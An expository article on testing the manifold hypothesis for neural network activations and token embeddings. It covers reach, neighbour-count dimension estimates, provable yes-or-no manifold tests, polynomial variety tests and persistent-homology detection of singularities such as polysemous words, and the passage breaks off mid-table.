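# Testing whether neural network activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold

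## What it means for activations to lie on a manifold

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that data recorded as long lists of numbers occupy only a thin, smooth part of the space of all such lists. For example, a greyscale photograph with a million pixels is one point in a space with a million axes. A point chosen at random from that space looks like television static, so photographs must occupy a small region of it. Under the hypothesis, that region is a smooth surface with far fewer than a million dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, apply the same idea to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note that many researchers credit part of deep learning's success to this kind of low-dimensional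 structure, and that the hypothesis is still under debate.

### Activations, token embeddings and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It stores one fixed vector (a list of numbers), called the token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. It looks up the embeddings of the input tokens before doing any other computation. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each embedding has 768 numbers.

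The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines the vectors at that position and all earlier ones into a new vector, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer for a given input. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in that vector, for example 4,096. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The running total is called the residual stream, and most studies of the geometry of language models use activations from it.

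In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) studied how Llama 2-7b, an open model from 2023, represents dates. He fed it the names of 29,503 songs, films and books together with their creators ("Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", for instance) and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. Each layer gives a cloud of 29,503 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis is a claim about the shape of such clouds.

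Token embeddings also form a cloud, but the number of points is fixed. GPT-2 has 50,257 token embeddings, whereas every new sentence adds to the cloud of a layer's activations. A finding about one cloud therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

### Manifolds, and shapes that are not manifolds

A manifold of dimension $d$ is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that looks like a piece of flat $d$-dimensional space. A circle has $d=1$ because any small enough piece of it looks like a short straight line, even though it takes a plane to contain the whole circle. The surface of a ball has $d=2$. The hypothesis is that activations lie on a manifold with $d$ far below the dimension of the activation space.

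A flat disc looks like a plane around each interior point, but like half a plane around a point on its rim. Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold with boundary.

Four arms meet at the crossing of a figure-eight, so the crossing looks like an X rather than a line however much it is magnified. A point like this, with no flat neighbourhood, is called a singularity. If a line is attached to the rim of a disc, the point where they meet is also a singularity, because the space has dimension 1 on one side and dimension 2 on the other. Both shapes are stratified spaces, meaning spaces made of manifold pieces, possibly of different dimensions, that meet along singularities.

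A cusp is a sharp point where a curve doubles back, like the tip of a thorn. The curve can be pulled straight without tearing, so it is a manifold under the loosest definition. But the manifold hypothesis concerns smooth manifolds, and the curve's direction flips abruptly at the cusp, so the cusp counts as a singularity here.

### Reach

A smooth curve with enough wiggles can pass through any finite set of points, including all 50,257 of GPT-2's token embeddings. Saying that the data lie on a manifold therefore rules nothing out unless we also limit how sharply the manifold can bend and how close it can come to touching itself. Both properties are usually measured by a single number called the reach.

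The reach of a set is the largest distance within which every nearby point has a unique closest point on the set. For a circle of radius 1 the reach is 1, because the centre is equally far from every point of the circle while anything nearer to the circle has a single closest point on it. The formal definition, which *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) restates from earlier work by Federer, goes through the medial axis $\mathrm{Med}(M)$, the set of all points that have at least two nearest points in $M$:

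$$\tau_M = \inf_{z \in M,\; y \in \mathrm{Med}(M)} \|z-y\|.$$

Sharp bends make the reach small because, as *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) explains, the curvature of a manifold with reach $\tau_M$ can nowhere exceed $1/\tau_M$. The reach is also small when two parts of a set nearly touch. If we cut a gap of width 0.02 into the circle of radius 1, the curve bends no more than before, but the midpoint of the gap lies 0.01 from each end, so the reach drops from 1 to 0.01. *Estimating the reach of a manifold via its convexity defect function* (2020) calls this a bottleneck, in which two points of the set lie exactly twice the reach apart. Every convex set, such as a straight line or a flat disc, has infinite reach. The figure-eight and the cusp have reach zero because, arbitrarily close to the singularity, there are points between two arms that have two nearest points on the curve.

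So a version of the hypothesis that data could contradict has numbers in it: the dimension is at most $d$ and the reach is at least $\tau$. (Fitting a manifold to data does not require anyone to commit to such numbers in advance, and a fit will return some surface either way.)

### Reading dimension from a count of neighbours

Nobody can look at a cloud in 4,096 dimensions, but one can count. Around a chosen point of a $d$-dimensional manifold, the number of data points within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$:

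$$N(r) \approx c\,r^d, \qquad \log N(r) \approx \log c + d\,\log r.$$

Plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance, and the slope of the line is the dimension.

If points lie along a line, one per unit of length, a given point has about 20 others within distance 10 (10 on each side) and about 40 within distance 20. Doubling the distance doubles the count, so the slope of log count against log distance is $\log 2/\log 2 = 1$. If the points are instead spread over a plane, one per unit of area, a circle of radius 10 holds about 314 and a circle of radius 20 holds about 1,257. The count quadruples, so the slope is $\log 4/\log 2 = 2$.

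The exact version of this idea is the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer use. Let $p_x(r)$ be the share of the data distribution within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is the limit of $\log p_x(r)/\log r$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. We can't take this limit with finitely many points, because below some distance there are no neighbours left to count. Researchers instead measure the slope of $\log p_x(r)$ against $\log r$ over a range of distances and call it the local dimension at $x$. An intrinsic dimension estimator is a formula that computes the same kind of number from distances between sampled points, often from those to the few nearest neighbours.

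The law holds only while the ball is small compared with the reach. On the circle of radius 1, a ball of radius $r$ around one of its points captures an arc of length $4\arcsin(r/2)$. At $r=0.1$ this is 0.2001, very close to the 0.2 that a straight line would give. At $r=2$ the ball contains the whole circle, whose length is 6.28, while a straight line would give 4. A bottleneck causes a larger error because a ball wider than the gap also collects points from the other side, so the slope jumps even though the manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Uneven sampling also distorts the count, and the slope comes out too low if points thin out away from $x$.

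In high dimensions, the geometry near a point has to be inferred from a narrow range of distances. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured a slope of about 53 around the token "#" in GPT-2. In 53 dimensions, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^{53}$, or about $9 \times 10^{15}$, but GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens. At that rate, going from 10 neighbours to 50,000 takes an increase in distance of only 17 percent.

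Some well-behaved shapes have one slope at small distances and another at large ones. In a long strip of width 1 with 100 points per unit of area, there are about 20 points within distance 0.25 of a central point and about 79 within 0.5. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the count, so the slope is 2. Within distance 5 there are about 1,000 points and within 10 about 2,000, which gives a slope of 1. A ball this large already spans the strip's width and can only grow along its length. Robinson and colleagues use a strip like this to illustrate a fibre bundle, a space that locally splits into a base (here the long direction) and a fibre (the short one). One natural reading is that the base is signal and the fibre is noise. This also gives a meaning to "near" in "on or near a manifold", since data scattered a little around a curve look higher-dimensional at small distances and one-dimensional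 at larger ones.

On a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the distance grows, but it cannot rise. At the joint of the lollipop it rises, and a test can look for this. Suppose there are 10,000 points on each unit of length of the stick and on each unit of area of a very large disc. Between distances 0.01 and 0.02 from the joint, the count goes from about 102 to 206, a slope close to 1, because most of the points that near the joint are on the stick. Between distances 1 and 2, it goes from about 25,700 to 82,800, a slope of 1.7, and the slope approaches 2 at larger distances.

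### Three claims that share a name

"Activations lie on a manifold" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most ambitious version, the single-manifold claim, is that all activations of a layer lie on or near one low-dimensional manifold. Papers still commonly assume this, including *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026). *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the claim to the layers after the token embeddings and treats the residual stream as a sequence of manifolds, each transformed by the next layer. It supports this with intrinsic dimension estimates, which are weak evidence because an estimator returns a number whether or not there is a manifold. Most formal tests address the single-manifold claim. One procedure with proven guarantees tests it in general form, and other methods search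 for singular points, where it fails. Robinson and colleagues found irregularities in token embeddings, but their tests don't show whether these persist into later layers. The dispute over dimension estimates across layers also concerns this claim.

A weaker claim is that the activations lie on several pieces, which together form a union of manifolds or a stratified space. Researchers have moved towards this claim partly in response to Robinson and colleagues. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), for example, cites their result and then assumes only that the data in every sufficiently small semantic neighbourhood lie close to a smooth manifold. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) assumes even less, only enough local regularity to sort prompts into groups of neighbours. If the number of pieces is unlimited, however, every data point can be its own piece, and the claim is again compatible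 with any data. Tests that compare one manifold with a union of several, or that look directly for a stratified structure, are relevant to this weaker claim.

The concept-manifold claim is about the activations for a single concept rather than a whole layer. Modell treats a concept as a space of values, such as an interval of years or a rectangle of map coordinates, and supposes that the model continuously maps each value to a distinct position in activation space. These positions form a concept manifold. An interval gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and a rectangle gives a sheet, any of which may twist through more dimensions than the concept has. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects many reported cases, including loops for the days of the week and the months, curves for historical years, and smooth surfaces for colours in image models.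 Researchers address this claim by testing single concepts, and by moving activations along a fitted curve and observing the output.

How far apart the claims are becomes clear from the way concepts are supposed to combine. Under the superposition hypothesis, in Modell's formulation, an activation is a sum,

$$x = \phi_1(z_1) + \dots + \phi_m(z_m) + \eta(\xi),$$

where $\phi_i(z_i)$ is the contribution of concept $i$ at its current value and $\eta(\xi)$ covers everything else in the text. Let each of 300 concepts be a perfect loop of dimension 1, in directions of its own, with all values free to vary independently. The loops alone then give the set of activations a dimension of 300. Clean concept manifolds are thus no evidence that a layer as a whole is low-dimensional. Nor does a singularity somewhere in the layer prevent the months from forming a loop.

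### What interpretability methods take for granted

Researchers care whether activations lie on a manifold because their tools rely on geometric assumptions that are often unstated. The plainest example is UMAP, a popular program for visualising high-dimensional data in two dimensions, which assumes that the points lie on a manifold. Its plots can keep close neighbours together but distort the distances between clusters, as *Manifold Bandits* acknowledges.

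Distances between concepts also depend on geometry. Opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the curve. If the model represents months on a loop, the distance along the curve is presumably the better measure of how different January and July are. But Robinson and colleagues warn that distances along a manifold become unstable where its reach is small, and may no longer reflect similarity of meaning.

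Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The standard method computes this vector by subtracting the average activation for one kind of input from the average for a contrasting kind, on the assumption that the concept varies along a straight line. Goodfire built a toy counterexample, a small network that predicts the next frame in a video of a car in a valley. The network's vectors for the car's position lay along a curve. Moving a vector along this curve made the car travel smoothly. Moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled frames and sometimes made the car jump to a third position.

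Dictionary learning makes the strongest assumption of the four. It is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as treating high-level concepts as directions in the hidden space. The method's main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a weight for every direction, a penalty or a fixed cap keeps nearly all the weights at zero, and a decoder adds up the remaining weighted directions. Training reduces the difference between this sum and the original activation. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by looking at the inputs that give it a high weight. The dictionary can hold many more features than the activation has coordinates because the directions only need to be almost perpendicular.

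A curved concept fits this scheme badly, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows that features can in principle tile a curve, each covering some of the concept's values, and still reconstruct the activations well. In practice, the features often end up as scattered local detectors. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end to "wire" at the other. None of the sparse autoencoder features on that curve had a label about rhyme. Their labels included words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption, and Norwegian names.

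## How a test differs from a fit, and a test with proven guarantees

### Every finite data set lies on a curve

It is easy to construct a smooth curve that passes through all 50,257 of GPT-2's token embeddings without crossing itself. The construction starts with a direction in their 768-dimensional space and uses each embedding's position along it, $t$, as the first coordinate. Two embeddings have the same $t$ only if the direction is perpendicular to the line between them. Each of the roughly 1.26 billion pairs of embeddings therefore rules out one flat slice of directions. Together these slices have no volume, so almost any direction gives every embedding a different $t$. For each of the other 767 coordinates, there is a polynomial in $t$ that takes the right value at every embedding. These polynomials define a curve through all the embeddings, and it can't cross itself because it has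 exactly one point for each value of $t$.

The same construction works for any finite set of distinct points, including 50,257 random vectors. The hypothesis can exclude something only if it limits volume and the tolerated error as well as dimension and reach.

The volume of a curve is its length. Suppose we have 1,000 points, each at least 0.5 from every other, and allow only curves of length 10 or less. If two of the points are within 0.1 of a curve, their closest points on it are at least 0.3 apart, so at most 34 of the 1,000 can be that close. At least 966 points therefore have squared distances above 0.01, which puts the average over all 1,000 above 0.0096. This proves, without fitting any curves, that no curve of length 10 or less fits these points with a mean squared error of 0.005.

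For surfaces, a limit on volume (here, area) is not enough. A tube of radius 0.00001 around a curve of length 1,000 has an area of only 0.063, so a surface of tiny area can still extend almost anywhere. A lower bound on the reach excludes such a tube, because its reach is no larger than its radius. But a bound on the reach is not enough by itself either, since a ball in 4,096 dimensions can contain an astronomically long curve of reach 0.1. The tolerated error also needs a limit, because if all the data lie within distance 1 of a centre, any manifold through that centre has a mean squared error of at most 1.

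### What a fitting method returns

Principal component analysis finds the flat subspace of a chosen dimension that lies closest to the data in squared distance. For 10,000 random points from a ball in 100 dimensions, the best-fitting plane accounts for little more than 2 percent of the variance, but the method still returns it and does not mark it as a failure. An interpolating spline, a chain of polynomial pieces that join smoothly, passes through any points it is given. Robinson and colleagues point out that UMAP and similar programs also find some smooth structure in any data, although the result may have extremely high curvature or dimension.

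The same goes for fits that use polynomial equations. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) starts from a fixed, finite set of points and looks for the equations of the shape they came from. The method allows for noise and singular shapes, but it assumes that such a shape exists.

A researcher can turn a fit into a test by writing down, before seeing the data, how much error on fresh data would count against the claim. The result matters in practice because, as Narayanan and Mitter noted in *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis* (2010), knowing that the manifold hypothesis is false for a dataset would be a reason to be cautious about applying manifold-learning algorithms to it.

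### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

A significance test assumes that a claim, called the null hypothesis, is true and measures the evidence against it. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the data near a point $x$ are spread evenly along a line. Each neighbour within distance 2 of $x$ would then have a probability of 1/2 of being within distance 1. If the data were instead spread evenly over a plane, the probability would be 1/4, so a low count within distance 1 is evidence against the line.

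Suppose $x$ has eight neighbours within distance 2, and only one of them is within distance 1. On a line, the probability that at most one of the eight is within distance 1 is 9/256, or about 0.035. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a significance level chosen beforehand, often 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is.

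The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. With eight neighbours and a level of 0.05, the test above rejects only at counts of zero or one, which gives it a power of 37 percent when the data come from a plane. With 40 neighbours, it rejects at counts up to 14, and its power rises to about 95 percent.

Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not confirm it, partly because the test may have low power. If two of the eight neighbours lie within distance 1, the p-value is 0.14 and the test does not reject a line, even though two is the average count for points on a plane.

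Running a test many times also produces false rejections. At a level of 0.05, testing each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give about 2,500 rejections even if the null hypothesis held everywhere, and at 0.001 it would give about 50. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false rejection below 5 percent. For GPT-2 this gives a level of about one in a million, which reduces the test's power. With eight neighbours, the smallest possible p-value is 1/256, so the test could never reject. A rejection would require at least 20 neighbours, none of them within distance 1.

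### A procedure that can answer yes or no

In *Testing the manifold hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2016) gave a procedure that returns a yes-or-no answer, and proved that the answer is correct with a probability the user chooses.

The data are independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{P}$ on a ball of radius 1, so activations would first have to be rescaled to fit inside it. The ball may have any number of dimensions, even infinitely many, and the proof requires no other assumptions about $\mathcal{P}$. The candidates form a class $\mathcal{G}(d,V,\tau)$, which contains every $d$-dimensional manifold in the ball with volume at most $V$ and reach at least $\tau$. They have no edges, so the surface of a sphere qualifies but a flat disc does not. A candidate may consist of separate pieces, but the bound on the reach keeps them at least $2\tau$ apart.

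The loss of a manifold $M$ is the mean squared distance from a random data point to $M$:

$$\mathcal{L}(M,\mathcal{P}) = \int d(x,M)^2 \, d\mathcal{P}(x).$$

The user chooses $d$, $V$, $\tau$, a tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ and a probability of error $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure then returns a true statement from this pair:

- Yes: some manifold in $\mathcal{G}(d,\,CV,\,\tau/C)$ has a loss of at most $C\varepsilon$.
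- No: no manifold in $\mathcal{G}(d,\,V/C,\,C\tau)$ has a loss of at most $\varepsilon/C$.

Here $C$ is a constant that depends only on $d$. Suppose, for illustration, that $C=2$ and the user asks about surfaces with area at most 10, reach at least 0.1 and loss at most 0.01. A yes answer guarantees that there is a surface with area at most 20, reach at least 0.05 and loss at most 0.02. A no answer rules out surfaces with area at most 5, reach at least 0.2 and loss at most 0.005.

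At least one of the two statements must be true, because any surface that makes the "no" statement false also makes the "yes" statement true. Both are true if, for example, the best surface of any permitted kind has a loss of 0.01, and either answer then counts as correct. Some such gap is unavoidable, because no finite sample is enough to distinguish a loss just below a threshold from one just above it.

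The test can return yes for data with a singularity. Suppose points are spread evenly along a figure-eight of length 4 that crosses itself at right angles, is straight near the crossing and bends gently elsewhere. Its reach is zero. Cutting it at the crossing and rounding off the corners gives two separate loops that come within 0.2 of each other and together have a reach of 0.1. The loops fit the points with a mean squared error of about 0.0005, which is below a tolerance of 0.01, so the hypothesis with reach 0.1 and that tolerance is true of the figure-eight.

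### How many samples the guarantee needs

In the 2013 preprint of the paper, Fefferman and colleagues give the required number of samples as being of the order of

$$n = \frac{N_p \ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_p = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^{d}} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right).$$

$N_p$ is roughly the number of points needed to represent a manifold. Within distance $s$ of a point, a manifold of reach $\tau$ stays within about $s^2/(2\tau)$ of its tangent plane at that point. For $s=\sqrt{\varepsilon\tau}$ this is $\varepsilon/2$. So the proof can replace the manifold with a finite set of its points, spaced $\sqrt{\varepsilon\tau}/16$ apart, and change the squared distances by at most $\varepsilon/64$. Fitting a manifold then becomes a version of k-means, the standard problem of placing $k$ centres so that each data point has one nearby.

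The ambient dimension does not appear in the bound. The proof removes it by projecting the data and the centres onto a random subspace, which nearly preserves the relevant angles and lengths. The dimension of this subspace depends on the number of points and the accuracy, not on the ambient dimension. A researcher would need no more samples for activations with 4,096 coordinates than with 768, as long as $d$, $V$, $\tau$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ stay the same.

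The dimension of the manifold matters enormously, however. For $V=1$, $\tau=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, with the unspecified constant in front of the bound set to 1, the formula gives:

| Dimension $d$ | $N_p$ | Samples $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | $2.0\times10^{9}$ |
| 2 | 1,100 | $2.0\times10^{11}$ |
| 3 | 32,600 | $1.7\times10^{13}$ |
| 5 | $3.2\times10^{7}$ | $7.3\times10^{16}$ |
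| 10 | $1.0\times10^{15}$ | $2.3\times10^{25}$ |

Each extra dimension multiplies the number of samples by 50 to 100. The tolerance is not strict, since a mean squared distance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.1 in a ball of radius 1. Robinson and colleagues measured a slope of 53 near GPT-2's "#" token, and at that dimension $N_p$ alone would be about $3\times10^{79}$.

These figures are upper bounds, so fewer samples might do. Narayanan and Mitter had already proved a bound in 2010 that does not depend on the ambient dimension. They covered the manifold with balls of radius proportional to $\varepsilon$, so for small $\varepsilon$ the number of balls grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, against $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ in the later paper. They also proved that, for a fixed error, any method of fitting a manifold needs a number of samples that grows exponentially in $d$. Their argument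 places many small spheres of radius $\tau$ on separate axes and draws the data from an unknown subset of them. The first $k$ samples come from at most $k$ spheres. At least half the time, the next data point comes from a sphere that has not been sampled, and the fitted manifold will probably miss it.

This lower bound applies to fitting. Every distribution in the argument lies exactly on a manifold in the permitted class, so the correct test result is always yes, and reaching it does not require finding the hidden spheres. The theorem therefore does not show that testing must be as hard as fitting.

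### How the algorithm searches

No finite list of numbers can describe every manifold in the class, so the algorithm has to make the search finite, and it starts by discarding dimensions. A set of $n$ samples lies in a subspace of at most $n$ dimensions, and Fefferman and colleagues prove that restricting the search to a subspace of about $2n$ dimensions reduces accuracy only slightly.

The algorithm then builds each rough candidate from short cylinders whose size is proportional to $\tau$. A flat $d$-dimensional cross-section through the middle of each cylinder approximates the manifold there. Each candidate uses at most a constant times $V/\tau^d$ cylinders. Their positions come from a grid, so only finitely many arrangements are possible, and the grid is fine enough that every manifold in the class lies close to at least one arrangement.

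For each arrangement, the algorithm blends the flat cross-sections into one smooth base manifold and attaches a perpendicular disc at every point of it. Any manifold in the class that stays close to the base crosses each disc exactly once, so the crossing points determine it completely. Within one cylinder, the algorithm looks for the crossing points that bring the manifold closest to the data, subject to a limit on how sharply it may bend. This is a convex optimisation problem, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and a computer can solve it in a reasonable time.

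Averaging the overlapping pieces with smooth weights then gives a single manifold. Fefferman and colleagues prove that its reach is at least a constant times $\tau$ and that its loss is at most a constant times the best achievable loss plus $\varepsilon$. The algorithm can skip this averaging, because the test only requires that such a manifold exist. It returns yes if any arrangement leads to a small enough loss.

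The optimisation is fast for any one arrangement, but there are far too many arrangements. The bound on the total number of operations is

$$\exp\left(C\,\frac{V}{\tau^{d}}\; n \ln\frac{1}{\tau}\right),$$

where $n$ is now the dimension of the space in which the search takes place. Activations with 4,096 coordinates need no reduction at the sample sizes above, so $n$ is 4,096. For a curve with $V=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, and with the constant again set to 1, the bound is $10^{40{,}960}$ operations.

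### What the guarantee offers and why nobody can use it

A significance test limits only false rejections, whereas the procedure of Fefferman and colleagues limits errors in both directions, so a yes is positive evidence for a manifold within the stated bounds. Robinson and colleagues call a failure to reject in their own significance test uninformative. The guarantee also holds for every distribution on the ball, while the neighbour-counting test above assumes that the points are evenly spread. But the user must collect the full number of samples before the guarantee applies, and gets no p-value, so a no doesn't show how far the data missed the threshold.

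The samples must also be independent. Activations meet this condition if each comes from a separately drawn text, but not if they come from successive words of the same text. Token embeddings cover the whole vocabulary, so they are the entire population rather than a sample. For this case, Fefferman and colleagues pose the same question about a fixed list of points, with the average over the list as the loss. The sample-size bound is then unnecessary, but the search is still required. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the search for the curve in the last example would take up to $10^{7{,}680}$ operations.

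Robinson and colleagues object that the 2016 paper omits the values of key constants, which makes the test impossible to use in practice. The proofs show that suitable constants exist for each $d$ but don't compute them. The missing values affect what the answers mean as well as how many samples are needed. If $C$ were 10 in the earlier example, a "no" answer would rule out surfaces with area at most 1 and reach at least 1. But the smallest closed surface with reach 1 is a sphere of radius 1, whose area is 12.6. No such surface exists, so a "no" would be true of any data.

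The objection is correct, but even if the constants were known, the procedure would take too many operations to be usable. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) describes the procedure as a theoretical framework and develops a heuristic method instead. Robinson and colleagues later built a practical significance test from the slopes of neighbour counts.

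### Polynomial versions of the hypothesis

Two recent papers keep the yes-or-no form but replace the class of manifolds with shapes defined by polynomial equations. Such a shape, called an algebraic variety, is the set of points where one or more polynomials are all zero. The equation $xy=0$ gives two crossing lines, and $y^2=x^3$ gives a curve with a cusp. Both have reach zero, so no class $\mathcal{G}(d,V,\tau)$ contains them, yet their equations have degree only 2 and 3. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) bounds the dimension $d$ and the degree $q$ of the polynomials, but not the reach or volume. Its class includes shapes of mixed dimension, such as a plane with a line through it.

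Their two answers have explicit numbers where Fefferman and colleagues have an unknown constant $C$. Either some $d$-dimensional variety of degree at most $2q$ has a mean squared distance from the data below $3\varepsilon/2$, or every $d$-dimensional variety of degree at most $q$ has a mean squared distance above $\varepsilon/2$. The number of samples grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Applying the general theorem of Narayanan and Mitter to the same class gives $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$. For $d=10$, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the older bound by about 16,000 and the new one by a little over 4.

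However, the constants in the improved bound depend on the ambient dimension in a way that Lerario and colleagues do not make explicit. GPT-2 shows why some such dependence is needed. A polynomial of degree 2 in 768 variables has 296,065 coefficients, and requiring it to be zero at a given point puts one linear equation on them. The 50,257 token embeddings give only 50,257 equations, so many polynomials of degree 2 are zero at every embedding. Unless the embeddings are in some special position, the common zeros of 767 of these polynomials form a curve that passes through every embedding. The claim that GPT-2's token embeddings lie on a one-dimensional variety defined by polynomials of degree 2 therefore excludes as little as the claim about a smooth curve did. Bounding the degree does limit the length of such a curve inside the unit ball, but for a smooth curve the limit is $2^{768}$.

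Lerario and colleagues prove that an algorithm exists but do not construct one. They show that the claim "a variety of this dimension and degree lies within this distance of the samples" can be written using only polynomial equations, inequalities and quantifiers over the real numbers. A general method can decide every such statement, but it requires a very large amount of computation.

Tamai (2026), in *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections*, gives an explicit algorithm for a narrower class, complete intersections. A complete intersection of dimension $d$ in a space of $D$ dimensions is the set where $D-d$ polynomials are all zero. Tamai requires their gradients to be linearly independent at every point of the set, which makes it a smooth manifold and so excludes singularities here too. A bound on the condition number replaces the bound on the reach. The condition number is large when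 a small change to the polynomials would create a singularity.

The main computational obstacle is finding the distance from a data point to the manifold using only the equations. Tamai replaces this distance with the values of the polynomials at the data point. This would not work for polynomials in general, because a polynomial can be nearly flat around its zero. For example, $x^3$ is only 0.001 at a distance of 0.1 from its zero. The bound on the condition number excludes such flat spots. Tamai proves that, under this bound, the squared distance is at most a constant times the squared size of the polynomial values for points away from the edge of the ball.

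The average of these squared values is a quadratic function of the polynomials' coefficients, determined by one matrix computed from the data. Eigenvectors of this matrix with small eigenvalues correspond to polynomials that are nearly zero on the data. The algorithm searches a grid of coefficients near those eigenvectors and checks that each candidate satisfies the condition bound and has a solution inside the ball. How much this narrows the search depends on the data, and Tamai does not guarantee a reduction for every data set.

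The algorithm reports that a manifold exists within relaxed bounds, that none exists within stricter ones, or both. When it reports that one exists, it also returns the manifold, so the test provides a fit too. The sample bound grows as $D^{q+1}$, which is roughly the number of coefficients in $D-d$ polynomials of degree $q$. With its constants set to 1, the bound is about $3\times10^{15}$ samples for activations with 4,096 coordinates, polynomials of degree 2 and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

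## Detecting points where a data set stops being a manifold

A manifold has no singularities, so one singularity anywhere refutes the claim that the whole data set forms a single manifold. A researcher can therefore test one data point at a time, checking whether its nearest 50 or 200 neighbours could have come from a piece of flat space. This should take much less computation than searching through candidate manifolds.

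A finite data set can't exclude a manifold with a tiny reach. Cutting two crossing lines or the figure-eight at the crossing leaves smooth curves, which still pass through every data point if none lies very close to the cut. A detector that uses neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 can at best exclude manifolds whose reach is large compared with 0.1. Choi (2026), in *Manifold Hypothesis*, gives conditions under which a researcher can certify that a smooth manifold lies close to the source of the data, but notes that even then the source itself may have branches or edges.

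Testing every point also brings back the problem of false rejections, so one high score cannot refute the manifold hypothesis until the researcher knows how often they occur.

### Persistent homology

On a smooth surface, the neighbours whose distance from a given point lies between two radii form a ring. At the point where two cones touch tip to tip, these neighbours form two separate rings, one on each cone. At a point on a line where two sheets cross, they form two rings that share two points. The result is a connected shape with four arcs between two junctions. It has three independent loops, whereas a single ring has one.

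The centre must be left out because counting pieces and holes can't distinguish a full disc from a full pair of cones. Both are connected and have no holes.

Homology counts such features: connected pieces in degree 0, loops in degree 1, hollows like the inside of a ball in degree 2, and so on. A sample consists only of separate points, so persistent homology links every two points within a distance $t$ of each other, fills in each triangle whose corners are all linked (and likewise in higher dimensions), and lets $t$ grow from zero. It records the values of $t$ at which each feature appears and disappears.

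For example, 12 dots equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 are 0.52 from their neighbours, so they form 12 pieces until $t=0.52$, when they join into one piece with a loop. At $t=1.73$ the triangles cover the centre and the loop disappears. The two cones can be represented by 12 equally spaced dots on each of two circles of radius 0.71, placed 1.41 apart so that every dot is at distance 1 from the tip. Between $t=0.37$ and $t=1.22$ these dots form two pieces, each with a loop. Features that last over a long range of $t$ probably belong to the underlying shape, and brief ones are usually caused by how the points were sampled.

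### Words with several meanings as singular points

Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, argue that words with several meanings must be singularities. The vector for "mole" should be close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", which should not be close to each other. Even if all possible meanings formed a manifold, giving several of them the same vector would glue distant regions together at one point. The neighbours of "mole", excluding "mole" itself, should then fall into as many separate pieces as the word has meanings. The neighbours of an ordinary point on a manifold of dimension 2 or more form a single piece. Synonyms don't affect the argument, because two words can share a vector without gluing different meanings together.

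Jakubowski and colleagues trained 127,151 word vectors with fastText, a program that gives each word one fixed vector, on a text of 65 million words. To score a word $w$, they scale all vectors to length 1 and take the $n$ nearest neighbours of $w$. They then replace each neighbour $v$ with its direction from $w$,

$$v \mapsto \frac{v-w}{\|v-w\|},$$

so that only the directions count and the density of words around $w$ has less influence. Finally they compute persistent homology in degree 0 and add up the lifetimes of the pieces. The sum, which they call topological polysemy, is proportional to the total length of the shortest network that links all $n$ directions.

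A high score means that a word's neighbours lie in widely spread directions, which may or may not be due to several meanings. The score does not count the groups that the neighbours form. Suppose 50 directions form two tight groups, with links of length 0.1 inside each group and a gap of 1.4 between them. The network has a length of $48\times0.1+1.4=6.2$. If the 50 directions instead form one loose group with links of length 1, the length is 49, so the word with one group gets a far higher score than the word with two. Jakubowski and colleagues call their way of summarising the lifetimes "rather crude".

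They compared the score with two counts of word senses. One comes from SemEval-2010, a benchmark in which people's judgements divide the uses of 100 nouns and verbs into meanings. The other comes from the dictionary-like database WordNet. The correlations depend on how many neighbours the score uses:

| Neighbours $n$ | SemEval senses (100 words) | WordNet senses (62,049 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
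| 40 | 0.411 | 0.096 |
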